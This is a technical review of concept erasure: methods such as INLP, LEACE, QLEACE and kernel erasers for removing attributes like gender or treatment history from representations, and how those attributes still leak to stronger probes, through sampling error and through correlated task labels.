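# Limits of removing attributes from representations: leakage to stronger probes and through proxies

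## What attribute removal is and how leakage is measured

Attribute removal, which most of the technical literature calls concept erasure, means editing the vectors inside a machine-learning system so that nobody can use them to predict a chosen property of a person, such as gender, race or medical history. These vectors are lists of numbers that represent texts, faces, voices or scans, and they usually carry more information than the task requires. For example, a vector computed from a short biography to predict someone's profession will often also reveal their gender. Researchers have published many methods for removing such information, and they usually test them by training a classifier on the edited vectors and checking that it predicts the property no better than guessing. But a classifier can fail even when the vectors still contain information about the property.

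### From input to vector to probe

A representation, or embedding, is the vector that a model computes from an input and uses for later predictions. The simplest kind gives each word in a vocabulary its own coordinate, set to 1 if the text contains the word and to 0 otherwise. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) compared this scheme, on online biographies, with an average of ready-made word vectors and with a neural network that processes the words in order and combines its intermediate states. Larger models have many layers, and practitioners commonly train a small classifier on the output of a late one, which is 768 numbers for the language model BERT. Any information about gender in these learned vectors is spread over many coordinates rather than stored in a dedicated one.

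A probe is a classifier that tests whether a representation contains information about an attribute. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes a procedure in which researchers freeze the model, run it on examples whose attribute is known, train the probe to predict the attribute from the resulting representations, and report how well it performs. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates and compares it with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can also respond to nonlinear combinations of coordinates.

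Much of Belinkov's review concerns the limits of probe accuracy as evidence. The probe is trained separately from the model, so its success shows that the vector and the property are correlated, but not that the model uses the property in its own decisions. Probes also do fairly well on vectors from a randomised model, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret on its own. A flexible probe may also memorise patterns in its training labels. These are reasons to prefer simple probes when studying what a model has learned. But a strong probe is safer for checking whether an attribute has been removed, provided it is scored on examples outside its training set, because a weak probe can easily miss information that remains.

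### Why people want attributes gone

One motive for removing an attribute is to make decisions fairer. A recruiter's software should not rank candidates by gender, but deleting names and pronouns from the text can leave other clues to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender, so orchestras also roll out a carpet. The sound of the shoes is a proxy feature, which means it helps predict the attribute because it correlates with it.

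Privacy is another reason to remove attributes. Hospitals have begun to share representations of medical images instead of the images, which saves storage, bandwidth and computing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that releases representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The same vectors may show whether the patient had a chest tube, which is treatment history that nobody agreed to share. Researchers also use removal to study how models work, by deleting a concept from a model's internal vectors and observing whether its outputs change.

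These purposes need different strengths of protection. Protection against linear classifiers may be enough if only a single linear layer will ever be applied to the cleaned vector. Once the vectors are shared outside the organization, others can train any model on them, including nonlinear classifiers.

### The families of erasers

Z is the attribute to be removed, and W is the task label that the representation should still predict after Z is removed, such as profession or diagnosis. An eraser is any method that changes representations so that classifiers can no longer predict Z from them. Representations are guarded against a family of classifiers if no classifier in the family predicts Z better than a constant guess. They are linearly guarded if this holds for classifiers that use only a weighted sum of the coordinates.

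The oldest erasure methods delete a direction that a person has picked. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes 2016 work in which Bolukbasi and others took differences between word vectors, such as "he" minus "she", and treated the main directions of these differences as the gender part of the space. If u is a unit vector along such a direction, the cleaned vector is x′ = x − (u·x)u, which has no component along u. The weak point is the choice of u, because Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender in word vectors spans dozens to hundreds of directions, many of which nobody would have thought of.

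Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) learns from data which directions to remove. It trains a linear classifier for Z and projects every vector onto the space where that classifier's weighted sum is always zero. It then trains a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeats the process until no new classifier predicts Z better than a constant guess. Each round removes one dimension when Z has two values. INLP used 300 classifiers on BERT representations of biographies, so it removed a large part of the 768-dimensional space.

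Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replace this loop with a minimax game. One player chooses the weights θ of a linear predictor to minimise its error, while the other chooses a projection P, which may delete only k dimensions, to maximise that error. Their algorithm, R-LACE, alternates gradient steps on θ and P. Because projection matrices are awkward to optimise over, it works in a larger convex set of matrices. They also prove that INLP can delete more dimensions than necessary when the predictor is a linear regression.

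In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived a formula for an eraser that needs no training loop. The formula rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the directions that covary with Z, and undoes the rescaling. Linear guarding holds exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of Z. Among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that achieve this, LEACE moves the vectors least in mean square. For a two-valued attribute, it deletes a single direction.

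Adversarial training changes the network that produces the vectors, whereas INLP, R-LACE and LEACE edit vectors the network has already produced. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) devised the standard mechanism in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* for a different problem, adapting image classifiers trained on one kind of picture to another kind. It trains three parts together: an encoder that computes the representation, a classifier for the task, and an adversary trained to predict the property to be hidden. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary leaves the vector unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the training algorithm sends back corrections that would reduce the adversary's error, and the layer multiplies them by −λ before they reach the encoder. Training therefore updates the adversary to predict the property better and the encoder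 to make that prediction worse. λ sets how much weight the encoder's updates give to hiding the property relative to the task.

Kernel methods extend linear erasers to curved boundaries. They map each vector through a fixed set of nonlinear functions into a much larger space and perform the linear deletion there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space.

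Their own eraser, Obliviator, belongs to a family that minimises a measure of statistical dependence between the representation and Z, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared strengths of the correlations between smooth functions of the representation and smooth functions of Z. With a suitable choice of functions, its true value is zero only if the two are independent. The cleaned representation then has the same distribution for every value of Z, so no classifier can beat chance. In practice, these erasers estimate HSIC from a sample and reduce the estimate by gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to reach zero.

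*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) combines the HSIC penalty with an autoencoder. One network computes a cleaned vector, and another reconstructs the original from the cleaned vector and Z. Because the second network receives Z separately, the cleaned vector does not need to contain it. Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence would together ensure complete removal, but they acknowledge that training on finite data may not achieve either. They say that users of earlier nonlinear erasers cannot tell whether the attribute is gone or merely harder to recover, and the limits of finite data suggest that their own eraser leaves some of the same doubt.

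### Who holds what

He and colleagues describe the sharing of representations as involving a custodian, an honest recipient and an attacker. The custodian holds the raw data with labels for both W and Z, fits the eraser and releases the cleaned vectors. The honest recipient trains a model for W on them. The attacker wants Z, and has the cleaned vectors and the true value of Z for some of them. For example, a hospital in a research network can look up the treatment history of its own patients, train a model on those cases and apply it to patients from the rest of the network, all without a copy of the eraser.

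The attacker may also have the task labels, if the custodian released them. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, so an attacker can make a decent guess about treatment from the diagnosis alone. Guessing Z from W alone is called imputation, and editing the vectors can't prevent it. Conditional leakage is the additional information the vectors give about Z, which lets an attacker tell which patients with the same diagnosis have a tube.

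It matters that the custodian commits to an eraser before the attacker trains. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested for leakage in this order. They finished adversarial training, froze the encoder, and then trained a new classifier on its output. The classifier had no access to the encoder or the original tweets. They count an attribute as leaked if such a classifier beats chance on unseen examples. The adversary's failure during training is poor evidence that the attribute is gone, because training shaped the encoder against that particular adversary.

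### Chance, accuracy and AUROC

Chance accuracy is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data so that each value of the attribute covers half the examples, which makes chance accuracy 50%. In the X-ray collection that He and colleagues used, 1,423 of 19,237 images show a chest tube, so always answering "no tube" is right 92.6% of the time. An accuracy of 92% would be slightly below chance on that collection but would indicate a severe leak on balanced data.

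For rare attributes, a ranking measure is more informative. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. An uninformative score gets 0.5 however rare the attribute is, and a perfect one gets 1. However, a score can be linearly guarded and still have an AUROC above 0.5. Suppose every case without the attribute scores 0, while three quarters of the cases with it score 1 and the other quarter score −3. Both groups average zero, so no linear predictor built on this score improves on a constant guess, but the AUROC is 0.75. The overall AUROC can also be 0.5 when the score discriminates well within subgroups, which is why He and colleagues compute AUROC separately for cases that share a task label.

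The score also depends on which examples are used to test the probe. If a logistic-regression probe is trained to its optimum and scored on the same data that LEACE was fitted on, after erasure, its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction. This confirms that the formula was applied correctly but doesn't show whether the attribute leaks in new cases. To test that on held-out data, He et al. fit the eraser on one set of people, train the attacker on a second and score it on a third, so that no face or patient appears in more than one set. A held-out score clearly above chance demonstrates leakage, while a score at chance shows only that this probe, with this much training data, found none.

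### Three datasets that recur

- Bias in Bios, from De-Arteaga and colleagues, contains 397,340 English-language web biographies in 28 occupations; the task label is the occupation, and the attribute is gender as the pronouns indicate it.
- DIAL is a corpus of tweets in which dialect, African-American or Standard American English, stands in for race, and in which emojis supply a sentiment label. The dialect labels come from a program that used the author's location and the words themselves, so the attribute is unusually easy to read from the text.
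- CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses, any of which can play the part of Z while another plays W.

### How an attribute survives

The attribute may remain in a form that the probe cannot detect. For example, the vectors of one group may form a tight cluster and those of the other group a ring around it. The two groups have the same average, so the representation is linearly guarded, but a small neural network can approximate distance from the centre and separate the groups almost perfectly.

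The attribute may also survive through a correlated feature. A representation used to predict profession has to distinguish nurses from surgeons, and this distinction carries information about gender if the two professions differ in their share of women. Removing the distinction would eliminate this proxy for gender but make the profession predictions less accurate. Removal can also succeed over a whole dataset but fail within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn in the INLP paper that gender may be undetectable across all the biographies and still predictable among the nurses.

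The last route is error from fitting the eraser on a finite sample. LEACE deletes the difference between group averages as estimated from the custodian's data, and the estimate is always slightly off, so a small difference remains in new cases. An approximation by He and colleagues implies that a linear score aligned with the remaining difference would reach an AUROC of about Φ(√((d−1)/(2np(1−p)))), where d is the number of coordinates, n is the number of fitting cases, p is the share of positives and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 768 coordinates and a balanced attribute, this comes to 0.65 with 10,000 fitting cases and 0.55 with 100,000. A real attacker would do worse because it must estimate the remaining direction from its own data. More fitting data shrinks this error but does not reduce leakage through correlated features or through forms of the attribute that a linear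 eraser does not touch.

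## What theory says about probe strength

Whether an attribute counts as removed depends on which classifiers an attacker may use to detect it. Every guarantee in the theory of erasure therefore applies to a specified family of classifiers, and most of the theory's results concern what happens when an attacker uses a classifier outside that family.

### Measuring what a given classifier can use

Mutual information, written I(X;Z), is the standard measure of how much a representation X reveals about an attribute Z. It is zero exactly when X and Z are independent. But it counts everything about Z that any computation could extract from X, however long that would take, and it is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of coordinates. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a substitute called V-information, where V is the family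 of classifiers an observer can run.

Each classifier f in V receives either a vector or nothing at all (written ∅) and outputs a probability for each value of Z. Three formulas define the measure:

H_V(Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](Z)]

H_V(Z | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Z)]

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

Here f[X](Z) is the probability that f gives to the true value of the attribute, so −log f[X](Z) is the usual cross-entropy loss, and "inf" means the lowest average loss the family can reach or approach. V-information is how much seeing the vector lowers the family's best average loss. For example, a balanced two-valued attribute has an entropy of 1 bit. If the best classifier in V always gives the true value a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.15 bits and the V-information is 0.85 bits. The definition also requires that a classifier be free to ignore its input, which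 ensures that V-information is never negative.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, used this to define guardedness. An eraser h ε-guards the representation against V if I_V(h(X) → Z) < ε. *LEACE* uses a somewhat broader definition that covers other losses, and the two definitions agree for cross-entropy.

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If X and Z are independent, V-information is zero for every family. Zero V-information for one family does not imply independence, since its classifiers may be too weak. If a family can already predict the base rate of Z, adding classifiers to it never lowers V-information.

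Mutual information and V-information can differ greatly for encrypted text. Xu and colleagues consider a message encrypted with RSA under a known public key. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text. But if V consists of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted message's V-information is close to zero. Decrypting the message raises its V-information without changing the mutual information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the same idea to benchmarks. Encrypting the inputs makes a dataset harder for a fixed family of models but does not change the mutual information between inputs and labels.

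An attribute could in principle survive in a representation in encrypted form. *LEACE* raises this possibility in a footnote and conjectures that blocking every nonlinear attacker would destroy much else in the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. This is a worst case, because nothing in ordinary training pushes an encoder to encrypt gender. Adversarial training comes closer to pushing it that way, since it penalises only what its own adversary can detect.

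### The theorem behind linear erasers

For linear classifiers there is a complete answer. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex in the output of a linear predictor, while a plain count of mistakes is not. *LEACE* proves that the following statements are equivalent:

- no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss;
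- the average vector is the same for every value of Z;
- every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.

We can prove that equal averages are sufficient using Jensen's inequality. Because the loss is convex, replacing each vector with its group's average cannot raise the expected loss of any linear predictor b + w·x. If the group averages are equal, this replacement makes all the vectors identical, so the predictor outputs a constant. Every linear predictor therefore does no better than some constant guess.

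Equal averages are also necessary. Suppose Z is 0 or 1, p is the share of ones, and logistic regression can do no better than guess p for everyone. Then the loss is at its minimum when all the weights are zero, so its slope with respect to each weight must be zero there. These slopes are the entries of E[(p − Z)X], which equals −Cov(X, Z). Since Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of X in the two groups, the averages must be equal.

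It follows that an affine map guards Z linearly if and only if its matrix sends the covariance with Z to zero. Many maps do so, including some that earlier papers had proposed without proving that they worked. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Reading from the right, x − μ is the vector's deviation from the overall average μ. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of X, is the rescaling step, which also makes different coordinates uncorrelated. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) P is the orthogonal projection onto the direction of Σ^(−1/2)Σ_XZ, where Σ_XZ contains each coordinate's covariance with Z. P picks out the part of the rescaled deviation that is correlated with the attribute. Σ^(1/2) returns that part to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from x.

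The rescaling matters because coordinates can share information. In *LEACE*'s two-coordinate example, x₁ and Z are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and x₂ = x₁ + Z. All the information about Z is in x₂. Setting x₂ to zero would guard Z, with a mean squared change of 2. The formula instead gives r(x) = (x₁, x₁), replacing x₂ with the best guess of it from x₁. This guards Z equally well, with a mean squared change of only 1, and keeps the part of x₂ unrelated to Z.

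### An attribute that linear guarding leaves intact

Suppose the data form four equal clusters, at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The attribute is 1 if the product of the coordinates is positive and 0 if it is negative.

| Cluster | Z | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Guess from the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 (wrong) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
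| (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Both groups have mean (0, 0), so their covariance with Z is zero, P has no direction to project onto, and LEACE returns every point unchanged. Logistic regression trained to its optimum sets both weights to zero and outputs a probability of 0.5 everywhere. Its loss is log 2, or 0.693, and its V-information is zero. But the mutual information is one bit, the maximum for a balanced binary attribute, because multiplying the two coordinates recovers Z without error.

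Even a linear classifier can do better than chance here. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 separates the cluster at (1, 1) from the other three, and guessing Z = 1 only on the (1, 1) side is right for 75% of the points. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses, not accuracy. Used as a logistic predictor, the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 has an average loss of 0.997, which is worse than the constant guess. The misclassified cluster lies three times as far from the line as the others, and logistic loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, while accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Fitting a logistic regression will therefore never find this line, but an attacker who maximizes accuracy directly could. AUROC would not reveal this either, since every weighted sum of these two coordinates has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

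Ravfogel and colleagues describe another way for loss and accuracy to diverge. A classifier that always gives the correct value a probability of 0.51 is right every time, but its loss is only 0.03 bits below that of a coin flip. A linear classifier with unlimited weights could scale up its confidence, which would lower the loss and reveal the leak. If the weights were heavily restricted, V-information might be very small even when accuracy is perfect.

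Linear guarding implies independence in one special case, when both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix. The groups can then differ only in their averages, so equalising the averages makes the vectors independent of Z. Learned representations are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

### Why later processing can recover the attribute

Applying a function t to a vector X cannot add information about the attribute Z, because an observer with unlimited computing power could compute t(X) from X. This is the data-processing inequality, a basic result about mutual information: I(t(X);Z) ≤ I(X;Z) for any function t.

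This argument fails for a restricted family, because the family may not contain the operation of applying t and then classifying the result. In the four-cluster example, if t multiplies the two coordinates, linear classifiers have zero V-information about Z before the multiplication and a full bit after it. Xu and colleagues regard this as a strength of their measure, since it explains why learning features is useful. A network's layers cannot add mutual information about a label, but they can make the existing information usable by a simple final classifier. Guarding a vector against linear classifiers therefore gives little assurance about what becomes available after a network processes that vector further.

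In practice, it also matters whether a linear task classifier trained on guarded vectors can reveal the attribute when only its predictions Ŷ are published. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that Ŷ leaks less than ε if the vectors were ε-guarded, provided that Ŷ and Z each take two values and that V consists of "discretized" linear classifiers. These classifiers can output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, depending on which side of a line the vector falls. The proof works because applying a threshold to a two-valued prediction gives the same split of the data, the reverse split or a constant. Any classifier in V that predicts Z from Ŷ can therefore be matched by another in V that uses the vector itself.

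The theorem depends on its assumption about the family of classifiers. If the line from the four-cluster example is the task classifier, Ŷ = 1 implies that Z = 1, and Ŷ = 0 leaves only a one-in-three chance that Z = 1. These predictions carry 0.31 bits about Z, even though Z is perfectly guarded against ordinary logistic regression. This does not contradict the theorem, because Z is not guarded against the discretized family, whose predictions depend only on which side of the line a point falls. In a companion result based on accuracy, if Z is balanced and no linear classifier beats a constant guess by ε or more, the total difference between the two groups' distributions of predictions is at most 4ε. In the four-cluster example the accuracy advantage is 0.25, so the bound is essentially 1, which the line's predictions reach.

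With more than two output classes, the protection can fail completely. A softmax classifier computes one weighted sum per class and converts the sums into probabilities, with the largest sum giving the highest probability. Each sum is linear and reveals nothing about a linearly guarded attribute, but choosing the largest is a nonlinear step. For the four clusters, the classes can have the weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the point (1, 1) the four sums are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the first class is the most probable, with a probability above 0.99 when α = 3. Each of the other clusters likewise gets its own class, so the predicted class reveals the cluster and therefore Z. Ravfogel and colleagues extend the construction to any arrangement in which hyperplanes divide the space into regions that each contain a single value of Z.

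To test this on real data, they used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT vectors of biographies in Bias in Bios. They then trained two linear models in a chain. The first assigns each biography to one of K unnamed classes, and the second predicts gender from the class alone. With K = 2, a chain trained to reveal gender recovered some information about it on held-out data, which they attribute to R-LACE generalising imperfectly. Ordinary classifiers trained to distinguish two professions leaked much less. But 4 to 8 classes were enough for the chain to recover gender almost completely.

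This experiment shows that a chain of two linear models with a softmax between them, in effect a neural network with 4 to 8 hidden units, can read gender from vectors on which linear probes were near chance. An attacker who holds the vectors could train such a chain. The experiment doesn't show that a normal 28-way occupation classifier leaks as much, because the training objective here was to reveal gender, so the classes did not correspond to professions.

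### Matching higher moments

If a quadratic classifier can still recover an attribute after linear guarding, one can try to guard against quadratic classifiers too. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the LEACE theorem to polynomial classifiers. A polynomial classifier of degree N computes weighted sums of products of up to N coordinates. Under convex losses, it can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the moments of X up to order N are the same for every value of Z. The first-order moments are the averages E[X_i | Z], the second-order moments are the averages of products E[X_i X_j | Z], and so on. The proof carries over almost unchanged because a polynomial in the coordinates is a linear function of their products.

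The four clusters pass the first-order test but fail the second-order one, because the average of x₁x₂ is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. A higher-order guarantee would rule out this case, but not similar cases with more coordinates. If eight equal clusters sit at (±1, ±1, ±1) and Z is the sign of the product of the three coordinates, the averages and covariances are the same in both groups. No quadratic classifier then beats a constant guess under a convex loss, while a cubic one recovers Z perfectly. In the same construction with N coordinates, no polynomial classifier of degree below N beats a constant guess under such a loss.

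For vectors confined to a bounded region, matching the moments of every order would make the vectors independent of the attribute. But the number of moments grows quickly with the order. A 768-dimensional representation has 768 averages, about 295,000 distinct second-order moments and about 76 million third-order ones. A custodian has to estimate all of them from a finite sample.

### When the eraser uses the label

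Quirke and Belrose derive QLEACE, an eraser for the second-order case. It gives each group its own affine map, which shifts and stretches the group until its average and covariance matrix match a common target. QLEACE finds the target and maps that together change the data least, using formulas from optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving it as little as possible. After erasure, no quadratic classifier can beat a constant guess on the data used to fit the eraser.

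LEACE applies the same map to every vector, so its output is a function of X alone. By the data-processing inequality, that output cannot contain more mutual information about Z than X did. To select the right map, QLEACE needs the value of Z for every vector it edits. Its output therefore depends on both X and Z, and the inequality does not impose the same limit.

A one-coordinate example shows how the damage arises. The coordinate is always 0 or 1. In group A the two values are equally common, while in group B only 10% of the values are 1, so a single value gives only a hint about the group. Rescaling each group separately to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 turns group A's values into −1 and 1, and group B's into −0.33 and 3. The groups now have the same average and variance, so no linear or quadratic classifier does better than a constant guess under a convex loss. But the four values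 are all different, so each one identifies its group with certainty. Quirke and Belrose explain the effect in images similarly. In their account, pixel values lie in a fixed box, each group's map distorts that box into a different shape, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn the shapes.

They tested this by erasing the class labels from image datasets, then training networks to predict them. They measured how hard the labels were to learn by description length, which is roughly the area under the curve of validation loss against training set size, so lower values mean easier learning. The following results are for four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with each pixel standardised first.

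| Network | Unedited | LEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 (vision transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

Erasing the labels with QLEACE made them far easier for the ConvNeXt network to predict, an effect Quirke and Belrose call backfiring. In their main CIFAR-10 runs, both of the modern architectures learned slowly from the edited images at first. After about 16 epochs (passes through the training data), the loss fell sharply and ended below that of networks trained on the original images. Stopping training early in an audit would therefore have made the erasure look successful. Simpler networks, with two- and three-layer perceptrons, also backfired on another image dataset, CIFARNet.

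An approximate version applies one map to all the data, so it cannot inject label information. It runs LEACE and then deletes the directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. This leaves some of the quadratic information behind, and in most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone did. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all the quadratic erasers they tried. Their experiments used raw images with ten-valued labels, so the size of the effect on a two-valued attribute in BERT vectors is an open question. But the injection mechanism applies to any eraser that uses the attribute's true value to choose its edit.

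### Guarding in a kernel's feature space

Kernel methods are another way to go beyond linear classifiers. A kernel κ(x, y) measures similarity and equals the dot product Φ(x)·Φ(y) of two longer vectors of nonlinear features. For a vector with two coordinates, a quadratic kernel corresponds to six features, which up to scaling are 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many. Since a linear eraser needs only dot products, it can operate on these features without computing them individually. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the minimax game behind R-LACE. It uses an approximation because the exact calculation takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples.

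Their eraser protected gender in word and sentence vectors against classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels recovered it. The four clusters show why. Among the six quadratic features, only x₁x₂ is correlated with Z, so the eraser deletes it, and no weighted sum of the remaining features predicts Z. But x₁ and x₂ remain, so an attacker can multiply them to get x₁x₂ back.

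A second difficulty arises when the custodian wants to release ordinary vectors instead of kernel features, because the erased features may not correspond to any vector. In this example, no point in the plane has x₁ = ±1, x₂ = ±1 and a product of zero. Ravfogel and colleagues train a neural network to produce vectors whose features are as close as possible to the erased ones, which adds an approximation to the already limited guarantee.

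Akbari and colleagues attribute the error to computing the features before erasing. Linear erasure in the feature space would guarantee independence from Z only if the features were approximately Gaussian. A sounder approach is to edit the vector first, recompute the features from it, and require that none of them be correlated with Z. Erasers based on HSIC aim for this condition, but it is much harder to satisfy because no closed formula gives the edit.

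### From the fitting data to new data

LEACE leaves a small difference between the group averages in new cases because the custodian estimates those averages from a sample. He et al. derive the approximate size of this difference. The formula assumes the vectors are rescaled so that each of the d coordinates has a variance of about 1 within each group. If the custodian estimates the difference between the group averages from n cases, of which a share p are positive, the sampling error in each coordinate has a variance of 1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(np(1 − p)). Deleting the estimated direction then leaves a true difference with a squared length of about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)).

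The error therefore grows with the dimension divided by the sample size. It does not depend on how strongly the vectors originally revealed the attribute, as long as that signal was large compared with the error. The earlier AUROC estimates for balanced attributes are based on this error, which is larger for rare attributes. In the chest X-ray data, each eraser was fitted on roughly 11,000 images, about 7% of which showed a tube, and the formula gives a surviving difference of about one standard deviation. A score aligned with that difference would have an AUROC of 0.76, which is again a rough upper limit.

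The CelebA results fit this. On new faces, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder. With about 93,000 fitting images, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.55 for a balanced attribute and somewhat more for rarer ones, so sampling error could account for most of what linear attackers found. Nonlinear attackers did far better, and sampling error in the averages cannot explain that.

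Checking a guarantee on new data runs into sampling error as well. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate of V-information from N cases is within

4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ) / N)

of the true value. B bounds the logarithm of any probability that a classifier in the family may state, and R measures how easily the family can fit random noise. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but it is larger for more flexible families. Take B = 5, 95% confidence and 10,000 cases. The second term alone is then 0.27, on a scale where a balanced attribute's entire entropy is 0.69, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 7 million cases. The bound is a worst case, and real estimates are usually closer than this. But the first term pulls against the choice of a strong family: the more kinds of attacker a guarantee covers, the more data it takes to confirm that the guarantee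 holds.

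## What theory says about correlated features

Stronger erasers, or more data to fit them on, can keep nonlinear classifiers from recovering an attribute. Neither helps when the task label is correlated with the attribute, because even a representation containing only the label would help predict the attribute. An eraser can prevent this only by removing some of the information about the label.

Suppose a collection of biographies is half of men and half of women, and everyone in it is a surgeon or a nurse. The task label W is 1 for surgeons, and the attribute Z is 1 for men. In this collection, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons.

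### What the label alone reveals

A custodian could release only the value of W for each biography. If a man and a woman are drawn at random, the man is a surgeon and the woman a nurse with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, in which case the man has the higher value. They share a profession with probability 0.32, and a tie counts half. The AUROC for gender is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, although the release contains only the profession.

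For any two-valued label, the best AUROC for predicting the group from the label alone is 0.5 + |β|/2, where β is the difference between the two groups' shares of positive labels (0.6 here). He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling. In their chest X-ray data, the diagnosis alone predicts a chest tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

The same rule applies to less direct proxies. Suppose some features of a biography are related to gender only through profession. If a score built on these features ranks surgeons above nurses with AUROC A, it will rank men above women with AUROC 0.5 + 0.6(A − 0.5), which is 0.74 when A is 0.9. Adding noise lowers both AUROCs, but the one for gender reaches 0.5 only when the one for profession does.

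If such a release is independent of gender, it cannot distinguish surgeons from nurses. Suppose a surgeon receives a given released value with probability a and a nurse receives it with probability b. Men then receive it with probability 0.8a + 0.2b and women with probability 0.2a + 0.8b. The difference is 0.6(a − b), so independence requires a = b for every value, which means surgeons and nurses receive each value equally often.

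The ceiling also gives auditors a one-sided test. If the vectors contain no information about gender beyond what profession provides, no attacker can exceed the ceiling. A higher score therefore proves conditional leakage, but such leakage can also exist when the score is lower.

### Splitting the covariance

Real representations contain more than the task label, and some of the rest may be related to gender too. The law of total covariance separates the two sources:

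Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Here q is the share of cases with W = 1. Among cases with W = 0, c₀ is the covariance between the representation and the attribute, ρ₀ is the share with Z = 1, and m₀ is the average vector; c₁, ρ₁ and m₁ are the same quantities for W = 1. The first two terms are the within-label part, which reflects differences such as those between male and female surgeons' biographies. The last term is the between-label part, which is large when the label is strongly associated with the attribute and the two classes' average vectors are far apart.

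Consider a representation with just two coordinates, W and Z themselves. Its covariance with Z is (0.15, 0.25), of which (0, 0.16) is the within-label part and (0.15, 0.09) runs through the label. LEACE turns the second coordinate into a constant and the first into W − 0.6(Z − 0.5), which takes four values:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Nurses | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Men and women now both average 0.5, so gender is linearly guarded. But the covariance is zero only because its two parts cancel, with −0.096 within labels and +0.096 through the label. Within each profession, women still score 0.6 higher than men, so anyone who knows a person's profession can tell their gender from the score.

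An audit of the whole population would miss most of this. Used directly as a score for gender, the released number has an AUROC of 0.64, well below the ceiling of 0.8. It ranks the woman higher in every man–woman pair that shares a profession, but only 32% of pairs do. Most of the other pairs are a male surgeon and a female nurse, and in those it ranks the man higher. The conditional AUROC of He and colleagues averages the AUROCs within each label, weighted by the number of pairs. It would be 1 for an attacker who scores women higher.

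Erasers differ in which part of the covariance they act on. INLP, R-LACE and LEACE are designed to bring the total to zero, which they can do by making the parts cancel. SPLINCE, a linear eraser that also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label, has the same target and the same problem. Erasers designed for full independence also remove nonlinear dependence on the attribute across the whole population, but they don't require independence within each label. TC-LEACE, which He and colleagues introduce, sets c₀ and c₁ to zero and leaves the part that runs through the label. In the example, it would keep W and replace the second coordinate with 0.2 + 0.6W, the best guess of gender from profession.

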